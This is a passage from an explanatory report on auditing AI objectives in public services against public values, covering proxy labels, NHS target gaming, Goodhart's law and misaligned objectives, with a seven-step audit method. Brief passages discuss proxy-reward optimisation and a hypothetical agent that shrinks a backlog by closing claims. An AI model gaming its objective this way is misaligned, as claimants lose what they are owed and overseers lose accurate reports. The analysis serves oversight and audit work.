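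No single score can represent parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the two systems have the same score, the 9-day version must score higher than the slow system. If their scores differ, one already counts as better. In an interview with Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang calls forcing a ranking on such options "a kind of value distortion". Chang proposes that designers teach AI models to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who then commit to one option. A British public research grant now supports Chang's work on such a design, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law.

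Some philosophers reject parity. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which Andersson and Hsieh revised in 2025, sets out two rival explanations. One system may be better without people knowing enough to tell which, or "better" may be vague, like "bald", and have borderline cases. An auditor can usually leave this dispute alone, because on all three views a small difference in score is weak evidence that one system is better. The explanation matters more for deciding what to do next. If the problem is ignorance, the agency should collect more evidence, but if the options are on a par, evidence will not settle the question and somebody has to choose.

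Handing hard choices to people may also be difficult in practice. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents that rely on optimising several objectives are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. Chang accepts that the change will be expensive, and an office with a million claims might have more hard choices than its staff can handle.

A designer could also keep the score and treat some values as limits. The agency would never send a debt notice without reasons or refuse anyone without a hearing, and within those limits the model would rank files by a single number. De Graaf lists a similar practice among officials, who set minimum levels for some values instead of trying to maximise everything. A large enough penalty in the score can have the same effect as a limit. If an agency could never recover more than €10 million in total, a penalty of €20 million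 for each unexplained notice would outweigh any possible recovery.

Limits work well for things an agency can guarantee, such as giving reasons for its decisions, but less well for accuracy, because every method of checking makes mistakes. An agency could meet a limit of zero wrongful accusations only by ending its fraud investigations, so the limit has to be higher, perhaps around 1% of the households checked. Tightening it to 0.9% would cost money, and dividing that cost by the number of wrongful accusations avoided again gives a rate of exchange between the two. Two limits can also conflict, for example when a duty to pay promptly leaves no time for a required hearing.

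The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a single score is a bad description of everything a service owes. An agency can still reasonably use one to rank files, provided that rights limit what it does with the ranking and somebody regularly reviews the rates inside the score.

### How officials cope

Officials faced conflicts between public values long before AI. In *Managing value conflict in public policy*, Thacher and Rein (2004) examine crime, retirement and refugee policy. They argue that officials sometimes balance conflicting values but often use other strategies, including firewalls, cycling and casuistry.

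Firewalls assign each value to a different organisation or department. One unit looks for false claims while another helps people to apply, and neither has to weigh the two aims. Each value then has a committed defender, but the conflict can return when both units deal with the same household. Thacher, in *Conflicting Values in Community Policing*, finds that conflict arises when police and community organisations that advance different values try to work together. Automation removes a firewall only if the agency merges the separate tasks into one system with one score. Cnaf, for example, has committed itself to using data mining to find unclaimed benefits as well as overpayments, and an independent appeals body can do its job whatever software the agency uses.

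Cycling means emphasising one value until resistance builds up, then turning to another. De Graaf describes this in social security, where an efficient system ignores individual circumstances, public outrage leads to more personal treatment, and eventually that treatment seems too expensive. Software makes it easier to change direction, since an agency can alter a threshold overnight, but it can also weaken the resistance that prompts the change. An official who refuses 50 people a week will hear what happened to some of them, but not if software makes the decisions and the official sees only a monthly success rate. A model trained on decisions from a strict period may also remain strict after the policy has changed.

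Switching repeatedly between options that are on a par is also risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps switching between two careers that are on a par, each time accepting a slightly worse version. Every switch seems justified, but the person ends up much worse off. An agency could do the same by replacing a fast system with a careful one, then replacing that with a fast one slightly worse than the first, and so on.

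Casuistry means deciding a case by comparing it with similar earlier cases. De Graaf's example is police officers judging how much force a situation justifies. Casuistry lets officials find a solution that fits the case, but it takes time and puts them under pressure. Automation removes it more directly than it removes the other two strategies. A statistical model also compares cases, but it learns which similarities predict the label, and whoever chose the label has already decided much of what matters. An official may learn that a claimant missed a deadline because of a funeral and remember how a colleague handled a similar case. A model with no field for funerals can't use that information. A large language model with access to the whole file and to past decisions could in principle make such comparisons, so automation need not always remove casuistry.

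Keeping an official formally in charge is not enough to ensure effective human oversight. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials manually reviewed parents whom an automatic system had selected, but de Graaf reports that they rarely corrected the result.

Thacher and Rein argue that each strategy can be rational in some institutions, even though none requires measuring values in a common unit. This seriously challenges the view that rational policy needs a single score. Their argument does not show that officials usually cope well, and both firewalls and cycling could leave some people badly treated for years. But automating without discussing the conflict may be worse, because the agency is likely to end up with what de Graaf, following Stewart, calls bias, a standing choice in favour of one value. De Graaf warns that algorithms hide such choices.

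### De Fine Licht's procedure

De Fine Licht proposes a more systematic approach, which begins by separating two kinds of conflict. Many criteria for trustworthy AI, such as accuracy, are derivative, meaning that they matter because they serve something else. An agency can settle conflicts between them by considering what they serve. It cannot do this when fundamental values such as democracy and legality conflict, because those values do not derive from anything further. De Fine Licht calls these conflicts incommensurable, using the term in the same broad sense as Herlitz (2024) in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*. In this sense, two options are incommensurable whenever it is not determinately true that one is better or that they are equally good.

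For derivative conflicts, de Fine Licht uses three rules that eliminate poor options without ranking all the others:

- **Dominance:** reject a system that is worse than another in some respect and better in none.
- **Supervaluationism:** if a criterion such as transparency is vague, reject a system that does worse on every plausible definition of it.
- **Maximality:** reject a system that is clearly worse than at least one alternative, and treat any of the rest as a rational choice.

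If a fundamental conflict remains, the people with a stake in the decision deliberate and then settle it by a method such as voting. De Fine Licht sets six conditions for this process. The agency must publish its decisions and reasons. Participants must offer reasons that others could accept. Everyone affected must be able to take part, including groups that officials usually overlook. Participants must cooperate on fair terms, and those who need to learn about AI must be taught. People must be able to challenge the decision and have it revised. Finally, an oversight body must enforce the other conditions.

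De Fine Licht applies the framework to the Swedish Public Employment Service, which used a neural network to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A neural network is a model whose many internal calculations are hard to interpret. The service used the estimates to sort jobseekers into those who needed little help, those suited to a particular support programme, and those too far from the job market for it. Caseworkers formally made the decision, but were instructed to follow the recommendation in most cases.

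The neural network was right in 68% of cases, and a simpler linear model that was easier to follow was right in 66%. De Fine Licht presents this as a conflict between accuracy and explainability, and argues that two percentage points matter when the service makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. But the service had also tested an interpretable combination of a decision tree and six linear models, which was right in 74% of cases. The main example of a hard trade-off may therefore not have been one, because this combination beats the neural network on both accuracy and explainability. The dominance rule would exclude the network unless the combination were worse in some other respect, such as fairness between groups.

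De Fine Licht accepts that the framework might have led the service to choose the more accurate model, but suggests there could be compelling reasons to keep the neural network, because the government had told agencies to adopt AI and the simpler models might not count as AI. This is a weak defence. The government's instruction gives the service a reason to ask what the government meant, but it hardly justifies giving jobseekers a less accurate assessment that is also harder to explain.

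The rules also leave more room for judgement than they seem to. When de Fine Licht applies maximality to the neural network and the simple linear model, the network appears inferior on legality and democracy, and its two extra percentage points of accuracy are not enough to compensate. Reaching that conclusion requires weighing accuracy against legality, which the rule was supposed to avoid. It also brings fundamental values into the stage meant for derivative ones. The boundary between the two kinds of value is already unclear, since de Fine Licht treats transparency both as a criterion for trustworthy AI and as part of what makes government legitimate.

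The deliberation is untested. A summary table in the paper describes a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers and experts as if it already existed, but according to the text, the service had none of these procedures when it launched the tool. A fair vote could also violate someone's rights. De Fine Licht wants agencies to record which core values are not open to compromise. That would help, but someone has to choose those values, and the choice may be as contested as the original conflict.

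Even a well-run committee would have been comparing how well each model predicted who would find work. The government had told the service to prioritise people furthest from the labour market. But a model can predict their poor prospects very accurately without showing which kind of support would improve them.

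## How a metric departs from the value it stands for

A metric can be faulty in three ways. It may measure the wrong thing, as predictive accuracy did at the Swedish employment service. It may measure the right thing at first but become unreliable once people or software start to target the metric. Or it may omit a value entirely, even if it measures the others well. One metric can have all three faults, but an auditor needs different evidence to find each.

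### Health costs in place of health needs

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to represent. The best-known failure of construct validity in AI comes from American health care. Many health systems there give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use software to choose who receives it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

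The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and label, which outsiders rarely get, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%. The model did not use race. Its label was the total cost of a patient's care over a year.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

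The gap arose because the label was cost, and Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underrate the needs of Black patients. This model's predictions were accurate, and at the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor checking for fairness could have compared predicted with actual costs, found the scores about equally reliable for both groups, and approved the model.

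The researchers trained three models in the same way, each on a different label, to see how much the label mattered. One label was avoidable costs, meaning the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
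| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first label to the last. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label, because each model predicted all the outcomes reasonably well.

Cost was a defensible choice because the programme aimed partly to save money, insurers already hold good data on costs, and the Society of Actuaries had also used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used algorithms. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so it could miss illness among people who seldom see one. Neither label measures who would benefit most from the programme. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs would.

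The doctors who had a say in enrolment corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing only the model's label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. By the time the study appeared, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better label for a future version.

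Even a label that looks like a plain fact can depart from the value it stands for. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study of which entries in medical records best predict a stroke. The best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed only strokes that a doctor had diagnosed and billed for, so the model was largely identifying people who use health care a lot.

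### Targets in the English health service

The American cost label was wrong from the first day, although nobody was manipulating it. Goodhart's law, by contrast, concerns metrics that work until someone pursues them. In the 1970s, central banks chose targets that had a stable relationship with inflation, and most of those relationships then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar claim, now known as Campbell's law, that people tend to corrupt social indicators once important decisions depend on them.

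England's National Health Service (NHS) tested this on a large scale. From 2001 it rated each of its organisations, called trusts, from zero to three stars every year, and the rating depended heavily on a few key targets. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs, while trusts with three stars could earn more freedom. Hood, who had devised the three families of administrative values, and the management scientist Gwyn Bevan studied the results in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) and *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

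| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments should see patients within four hours | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
| Ambulances should reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | The number of trusts above 75% rose from 1 of 17 in the year to March 2000 to 14 in the year to March 2005 | A third of trusts had "corrected" times to less than eight minutes |
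| Nobody should wait more than nine months for a planned admission | The number who did fell from 185,000 in March 1998 to 41 in March 2005 | Auditors who checked 41 trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at three |

Reported performance was much worse where there were no star ratings. Wales had the same ambulance target, but its response rate stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004. In March 2003, hardly anyone in England had waited over a year for a planned admission, compared with 16% of patients on waiting lists in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. This is good evidence that the ratings changed the reported figures, but weaker evidence that they changed care. The threat of dismissal gave English managers a reason both to improve care and to cheat, and Welsh managers had less reason to do either.

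Patients' own accounts are more useful here. In the 2002/03 survey, 69% of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. Two years later 77% said so, while the official figure was 96%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but they had no targets to meet, and their answers suggest a real improvement that the official figures exaggerated. Spot checks at 55 trusts also led to the conclusion that reporting errors did not undermine the national trends. Bevan and Hood think nobody would want to go back to performance before the targets.

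Eye clinics in Bristol met the waiting-time target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. The recorded waiting times for new patients may still have been accurate throughout.

Bevan and Hood borrow a description of most health indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", because they prompt an inquiry instead of giving an answer. Even waiting times, which seem as easy to read as a dial, depended on judgement. The trusts had to decide when the clock started and which calls were life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

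Gaming can level off before it makes a metric worthless. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2019) simulates people who compete on a proxy. Corruption settles at a level that depends on how much the proxy captures about the real goal and on how strongly people want to do their job well. This result fits the English mixture of progress and gaming better than Strathern's wording does. It also suggests that an agency that replaces officials with software loses whatever restraint came from their desire to do their job well.

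### How far to trust the top of a ranking

A metric can fail as a target even when nobody cheats. Thomas and Uminsky summarise a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant in which only the adversarial form of Goodhart's law involves people exploiting the metric. In the regressional form, choosing the highest scores also means choosing the largest errors. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for extreme ones. In the causal form, the metric is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the metric may do nothing for the goal.

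Suppose an agency ranks 10,000 files by apparent overpayment. No real overpayment exceeds €5,000, but 20 files each appear to show more than €50,000 because somebody misplaced a decimal point. Inspectors who check the top 1,000 files will find 980 with real overpayments, but if they check only the top 20, they will find only typing mistakes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this problem with the equation

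*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *M* is the metric, *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. They ask what happens to *G* among the cases with the highest *M*. Goodhart's law is weak if pursuing the metric further becomes useless, and strong if it becomes harmful. The answer depends on the tails of the distributions, which describe how often very large values occur. A normal distribution, like that of adults' heights, has light tails, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average. A power law, like that of city sizes, has heavy tails, so a few values are enormous.

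If the goal and the error are independent and both are normal, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, although the metric slowly becomes less informative about the remaining cases. If the error follows a power law and the goal has a maximum, the goal first improves and then falls back towards the level of a random draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give rough rules for how selective an agency can be before the metric stops helping. For a correlation *ρ* between metric and goal, let *ε* = √(1/*ρ*² − 1). With heavy-tailed errors, the metric can stop helping when the selected fraction falls below about *ε*. With normal errors, it stays informative down to a selected fraction of about exp(−1/(2*ε*²)).

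| Correlation between metric and goal | Limit with normal errors | Limit with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top 12% | Top 49% |
| 0.99 | Top one in 50 billion | Top 14% |
| 0.99995 | None in practice | Top 1% |

A correlation of 0.9 between a metric and its goal across a whole population would please most developers, but it is poor evidence about the few cases at the very top of the ranking. Public bodies often act only on those cases, such as the 3% whom the American hospital selected automatically. How extreme the goal's own values can be also matters. If a few real frauds are so large that they far exceed any error in the data, it is sensible to pursue the highest scores.

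Errors are seldom independent of the goal, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and define the outcomes by what happens to the goal itself:

- **No Goodhart effect:** the metric stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the metric stops being informative, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the goal stays below its maximum.
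- **Strong:** the goal falls to its minimum.

When the goal and the error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign even if the two are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. The effect is then strong, and making the error's tail lighter makes the goal fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a metric is safe just because extreme errors are rare, since it also matters where they occur. If the households with the most unstable incomes have the least accurate records, a ranking by apparent overpayment could lead inspectors to the people a mistaken check would hurt most.

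Experiments suggest that the harmful pattern is common but not inevitable. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised proxy rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids with a goal and a cliff. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure on the proxy increased. They propose stopping optimisation before the true reward falls, but an agency could do this only if it had some idea of how far its proxy was from the real goal. The environments and rewards were artificial, so the percentage can't be used to estimate how often the same thing would happen in a public service.

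### Leaving a value out

The results on tails assume that the metric is at least a noisy version of the whole goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a metric that leaves out part of the goal. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but all the attributes draw on limited resources, and each has a minimum level. A machine pursues an objective that omits at least one attribute.

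Their first theorem states that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, so the machine would not yet have settled.

Suppose a benefits office divides ten units of effort between speed, *x*, and care, *y*, and the true worth of the service is √*x* + √*y*. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of speed or care adds less than the one before.

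| Effort (*x*, *y*) | Speed term √*x* | Care term √*y* | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| (5, 5) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 0.00 | 3.16 |

An objective that counts only speed moves the office from (5, 5) to (10, 0). The speed term rises from 2.24 to 3.16, but true worth falls from 4.47 to 3.16. Almost two-thirds of that loss comes from giving up the last unit of care. Under the same objective, an office that started at (1, 9), with careful but very slow decisions, would gain true worth until it reached (5, 5). An evaluation at that point would correctly report a success, but the office would then lose more than it had gained as it moved to (10, 0).

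The loss in this example is limited because care cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions for unlimited losses. The first is compactness, which here means roughly that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute ensure this, provided that each attribute contributes separately to worth and to resource use, and that increasing an attribute never takes almost no resources. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for the machine to eventually push worth below whatever level people regard as intolerable.

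The first condition matters because omitting care would do no damage if true worth were *x* + *y*. Speed would then fully compensate for lost care, and (10, 0) would be as good as (5, 5). Few people would accept this in a benefits office, where no amount of speed makes up for decisions that nobody has checked.

The theorem also assumes that the machine pursues its objective as far as possible, which most agencies do not do. A model that ranks files cannot move staff between tasks, although a manager who is accountable for its results can. An inefficient office may also be able to improve both speed and care for some time, for example because correct decisions lead to fewer complaints, and the two start to conflict when the easy improvements run out.

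Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change the attributes its objective omits, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The other is to keep updating the objective to cover whatever people currently care about most. This guarantees improvement for a while if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people can respond. An agency that reviews its objective every five years but adjusts its software every month does not meet the second condition.

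### Which faults a list of values can reveal

A list of values is most useful for finding omissions, because an auditor can compare it with the written objective before launch and without any data. The theorem helps to identify the dangerous omissions, which are those where the missing value competes with the objective for the same staff or money, can fall a long way before anyone intervenes, and does more harm with each further loss. The follow-up appointments in Bristol met all three conditions. They needed the same doctors as the new appointments, no target protected them, and some of the patients were going blind. But lists of public values contain general words like "reliability", and only someone who knew eye clinics would have connected that word to follow-up appointments.

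Lists are less useful for construct validity. Comparing the American label with the programme's purpose raises a doubt, since spending is not the same as illness, and an auditor with equity on the list would know to compare groups. But only data on patients' health, separate from the costs the model had learned to predict, could show that Black patients at the threshold had one more chronic condition than White patients, or that a different label would nearly double Black patients' share of places.

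Even good data from before the launch can mislead an agency about the effects of Goodhart's law, because nobody yet had a reason to distort them. Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. If he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his killings below it. An agency therefore needs evidence from after the launch, from people who are not accountable for meeting the target. Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data, random visits and less predictable assessments.

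A random audit of 6,000 files, the size of Cnaf's, would include only about 60 from the top 1% of scores, too few to reveal much about rare and very large errors. To check the tails, the agency would also have to draw extra files from the top of the ranking and establish what each household was owed.

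## How to audit an AI objective against public values

An audit should start with the documents, because an objective that leaves out half of the legal purpose may need rewriting before anyone pays for data. The seven steps below follow that order:

1. Locate every objective.
2. Compare the objectives with the legal purpose of the service.
3. List the values that the service owes, by family.
4. Give each value a status: optimised, protected by a limit, monitored or omitted.
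5. Test the measures.
6. Compute the trade-offs.
7. Record who decided, and when somebody will review the decision.

These steps combine parts of published tools, but they are not an official standard and nobody has tested them as a set. Kattel and Gronchi (2025) describe several of the tools for the British civil service in *Public Design Evidence Review*. The tool closest to these steps is Public Value Mapping, which Bozeman and Sarewitz set out in 2011. An analyst who uses it identifies the core public values, assesses failures and successes against criteria, studies how the values relate to one another, and compares the result with market performance. Kattel and Gronchi treat such tools as heuristics that help managers explore a problem, and an audit of an AI objective should be treated as a heuristic too.

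### From the objectives to the legal purpose

The auditor first collects the label, the loss function, the threshold, any written instructions, the managers' targets and the terms of payment, and writes down what would count as doing better under each. The answers often differ. For example, a model may rank files by the size of the likely overpayment while a manager's target is the number of files closed, so staff skip the large, difficult cases that the model ranks highest. The auditor should record both objectives, even if only one appears in the official description.

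For the second step, *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Making* (Andrews, 2022) proposes that a public institution's mandate should supply the basic incentives and purpose of its AI systems. Andrews, who writes about Australia, observes that government software often mixes legislation with departmental policies that may override or undermine it. This suggests comparing the statute, the department's policy and the system's objectives side by side. If the statute requires paying each claimant what is due but the policy is to find large overpayments, the gap is a matter for lawyers and ministers, and retraining the model would not close it. If the policy already covers errors in both directions and only the label does not, the developers can fix the label.

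Andrews also warns that automating individual decisions can shift incentives from human outcomes to money and efficiency. The warning is based on experience rather than measurement, but an auditor can check for this shift. If every objective in the third column is stated in money and the statute mentions no financial goals, the service has probably drifted from its statutory purpose.

### Values and their status

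In the third step, the auditor turns each value found with Hood's families and the longer inventory into a duty that a colleague could check. "Fairness" might become "the office hears a claimant before it stops a payment". Most of the duties will come from statutes, court rulings and complaints files, and claimants can point out others that officials have stopped noticing.

There is no set procedure for auditing an AI objective against public values. *Public values assessment as a practice* (Huijbregts, George and Bekkers, 2021) reviewed 114 empirical studies of how people identify, reflect on and decide on public values, and concluded that the right approach depends on the policy issue. Only 10 of the studies came from public administration, while almost half came from environmental science and ecology, so the review provides little evidence about benefits offices.

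In the fourth step, the auditor gives each value one of four statuses. The auditor can choose the status by asking what would happen if the service did worse on that value.

| Status | If the service does worse on the value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | The score or target that people are trying to improve gets worse | Money found in overpayments |
| Protected by a limit | The office may not go ahead, however large the gain | No suspension before a hearing |
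| Monitored | A report shows the decline, and somebody may or may not act | Complaints per month |
| Omitted | Nothing happens | Underpayments that nobody looks for |

The status describes the whole service, but the auditor should also note which part of the service it depends on. For example, a model can safely omit hearings if officials always hold them. The limit then depends on the officials, and later staff cuts could remove it without any change to the software.

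Agencies are likely to claim the third status too often. If a dashboard tracks 40 values but none of its figures has ever led anyone to change anything, those values are closer to "omitted" than monitored. Monitoring becomes a limit only when a named person has to act once a figure passes a set point. Omission is not always a fault. For example, a model that forecasts how many letters an office will print can leave out most of the values in Hood's table.

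### Testing, costing and recording

In the fifth step, the auditor checks each measure for common faults by asking whether it matches an independent source, whether the people who report it gain from a good figure, and whether it covers every group. Sample size often limits what the auditor can conclude. If an office checks 2,000 random files and finds 100 errors, its error rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6%. If only 100 of those files belong to a minority group and 5 contain errors, the estimate for the group is also 5%, but the interval runs from about 2% to 11%. The group's true error rate could be twice the overall rate even though the two estimates are equal.

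In the sixth step, the auditor compares at least two designs, because judging a trade-off requires an alternative. The auditor reports each consequence in its own unit and adds up only comparable ones. Moore's Public Value Account, reproduced by Kattel and Gronchi, is a good template. Besides financial costs and results, it covers unintended consequences, the social cost of using state authority, and the satisfaction of both people who receive a service and people who must meet an obligation. It also separates fairness in the treatment of individuals from fairness in the overall pattern of results. For a few years from 2015, South Australia required a similar account with each cabinet proposal, so the format is at least practical.

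Conventional cost-benefit analysis, which converts everything to money, is weaker for this purpose. Kattel and Gronchi cite Sharpe and colleagues, who identify three situations that cost-benefit analysis handles badly: structural change, effects with no common measure, and uncertainty so deep that nobody can list the possible outcomes. Audits of AI objectives will often involve the second, and a system that changes how a whole office works may involve all three.

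In the seventh step, the agency records who chose each status and limit, on what authority, why, and when the choice expires. This lets an audit show who set the limits, though who may set them is a separate question about democratic authority. Huijbregts and colleagues distinguish the people who initiate an assessment of values, those who carry it out and those who take part in it. Recording all three would show whether any claimants took part. The record should also list the changes that trigger an early review, including a new model, threshold, contract or staffing level.

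### What an auditor can inspect

How much evidence an auditor can get depends on the kind of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides what people call AI into five types. It separates two types only where their technical differences matter for public values such as accountability. The two right-hand columns of the table below adapt the typology to audits of objectives.

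| Type | How it works | Main evidence about the objective | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the decision rules | The rules, next to the law and policy they should express | Thousands of rules may interact |
| Glass-box | A model learns rules from data, and experts can read them | The label, training data and coefficients | Past decisions may carry old inequalities into the data |
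| Black-box | A model learns rules that even experts cannot usefully read | The label, training data and tests of behaviour | No exact explanation of a single decision |
| General-purpose | An agency adapts a model that already has broad abilities | The agency's instructions, and tests on its own cases | An outside company usually controls the training |
| Agentic | A system pursues a goal through a series of actions | Its instructions, permissions and logs, with live monitoring | Responsibility spreads across many steps |

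General-purpose systems are a subset of black-box systems, and agentic systems are usually general-purpose systems with added tools.

Hand-coded systems can be harder to audit than they look. Rystrøm and colleagues point to benefits software in Florida, Texas and California whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from policy distortions in the software. Correctly coded rules can also discriminate. In their hypothetical example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment could exclude women on maternity leave. To find this problem, an auditor would have to run the rule on realistic cases as well as read it.

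The glass-box example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression, like Cnaf's model, so an expert can read how much each variable adds to the score. This helps a family that wants to contest its score, but it is less useful for judging the objective, because coefficients show how a model predicts its label, not whether the label is the right one. The difference between glass-box and black-box systems therefore matters less for auditing an objective than for explaining decisions. Agencies usually develop black-box models in-house, according to Rystrøm and colleagues, and an auditor can check the label of a neural network as easily as that of a regression.

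Auditors have even less access to general-purpose systems, because the provider usually holds the training data and knows what it trained the model to do. The agency controls the instructions it gives the model and can run its own tests, but it may be tempted to rely on the provider's general test results instead. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was supposed to guide business owners through regulations, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot's aim was reasonable, and general benchmarks were unlikely to reveal the error, but a few dozen questions from a local employment lawyer might have revealed it.

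Asking such a system to explain itself is a poor substitute for testing, since its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. An auditor should also run each test several times, because systems that generate text can give different outputs for the same input. Andrews makes this objection to machine learning in general, but it is wrong for a fixed logistic regression, which always gives the same file the same score.

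An agentic system's final result may look good even when the steps it took were bad. Suppose an office tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims, and the agent closes every claim with a missing document. The backlog shrinks as instructed, but an auditor who sampled only completed decisions would miss the closed claims. The evidence therefore has to include what the agent was allowed to do, what it did at each step, and whether anyone could stop it. Estonia is moving its public service chatbot, Bürokratt, toward agentic use and aims in the long term to have it coordinate the agents of different government bodies.

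Auditors of AI agents have little research to draw on so far. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025, and none studied an agentic system. For 55% of the papers, they could not tell with certainty which type of AI the paper studied. The typology builds on five public values, a list that Rystrøm and colleagues say is not exhaustive. The list does not include resilience, so an auditor who uses the typology should still work through Hood's lambda family.

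### A worked example

In this invented example, a benefits office handles 100,000 claims, of which 95,000 are correct, and has enough staff to review 5,000. The law requires the office to pay each claimant what is due.

Design A uses a glass-box model to select the 5,000 claims with the largest expected overpayments. Reviewers find overpayments of £1,000 each in 1,500 of them. A random draw of 5,000 would contain about 250 incorrect claims, so the model selects incorrect claims much better than chance. The other 3,500 claims are correct, but the office suspends payment to 700 of these claimants while it investigates.

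Of the correct claimants, 20,000 have irregular earnings and 75,000 have steady earnings. Design A reviews 1,750 from each group, so a correct claimant with irregular earnings is almost four times as likely to face a review. Design B carries out the same number of reviews but reviews both groups at the same rate, and it suspends nobody before a hearing. It finds 1,300 overpayments.

| | Design A | Design B |
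|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found | £1,500,000 | £1,300,000 |
| Correct claimants reviewed | 3,500 | 3,700 |
| Review rate, 20,000 with irregular earnings | 8.75% (1,750) | 3.9% (779) |
| Review rate, 75,000 with steady earnings | 2.33% (1,750) | 3.9% (2,921) |
| Correct claimants suspended before a hearing | 700 | 0 |

The office does not know in advance which claims are correct, so it would have to estimate these rates from random audits and adjust the selection for each group. The rates would therefore be only roughly equal.

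| Value | Family | Status in A | Status in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding overpayments | Sigma | Optimised | Optimised |
| Sparing claimants' time | Sigma | Omitted | Omitted |
| Equal treatment of correct claimants | Theta | Omitted | Protected by a limit |
| Hearing before suspension | Theta | Omitted | Protected by a limit |
| Correcting underpayments | Theta | Omitted | Omitted |
| Working under strain | Lambda | Omitted | Omitted |

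Design B is fairer in two respects, but it still leaves out half of the legal purpose. Some of the 5,000 incorrect claims are probably underpayments, and neither design is built to find them. An auditor who started by comparing A and B could spend weeks on the trade-off between money and fairness without noticing this omission.

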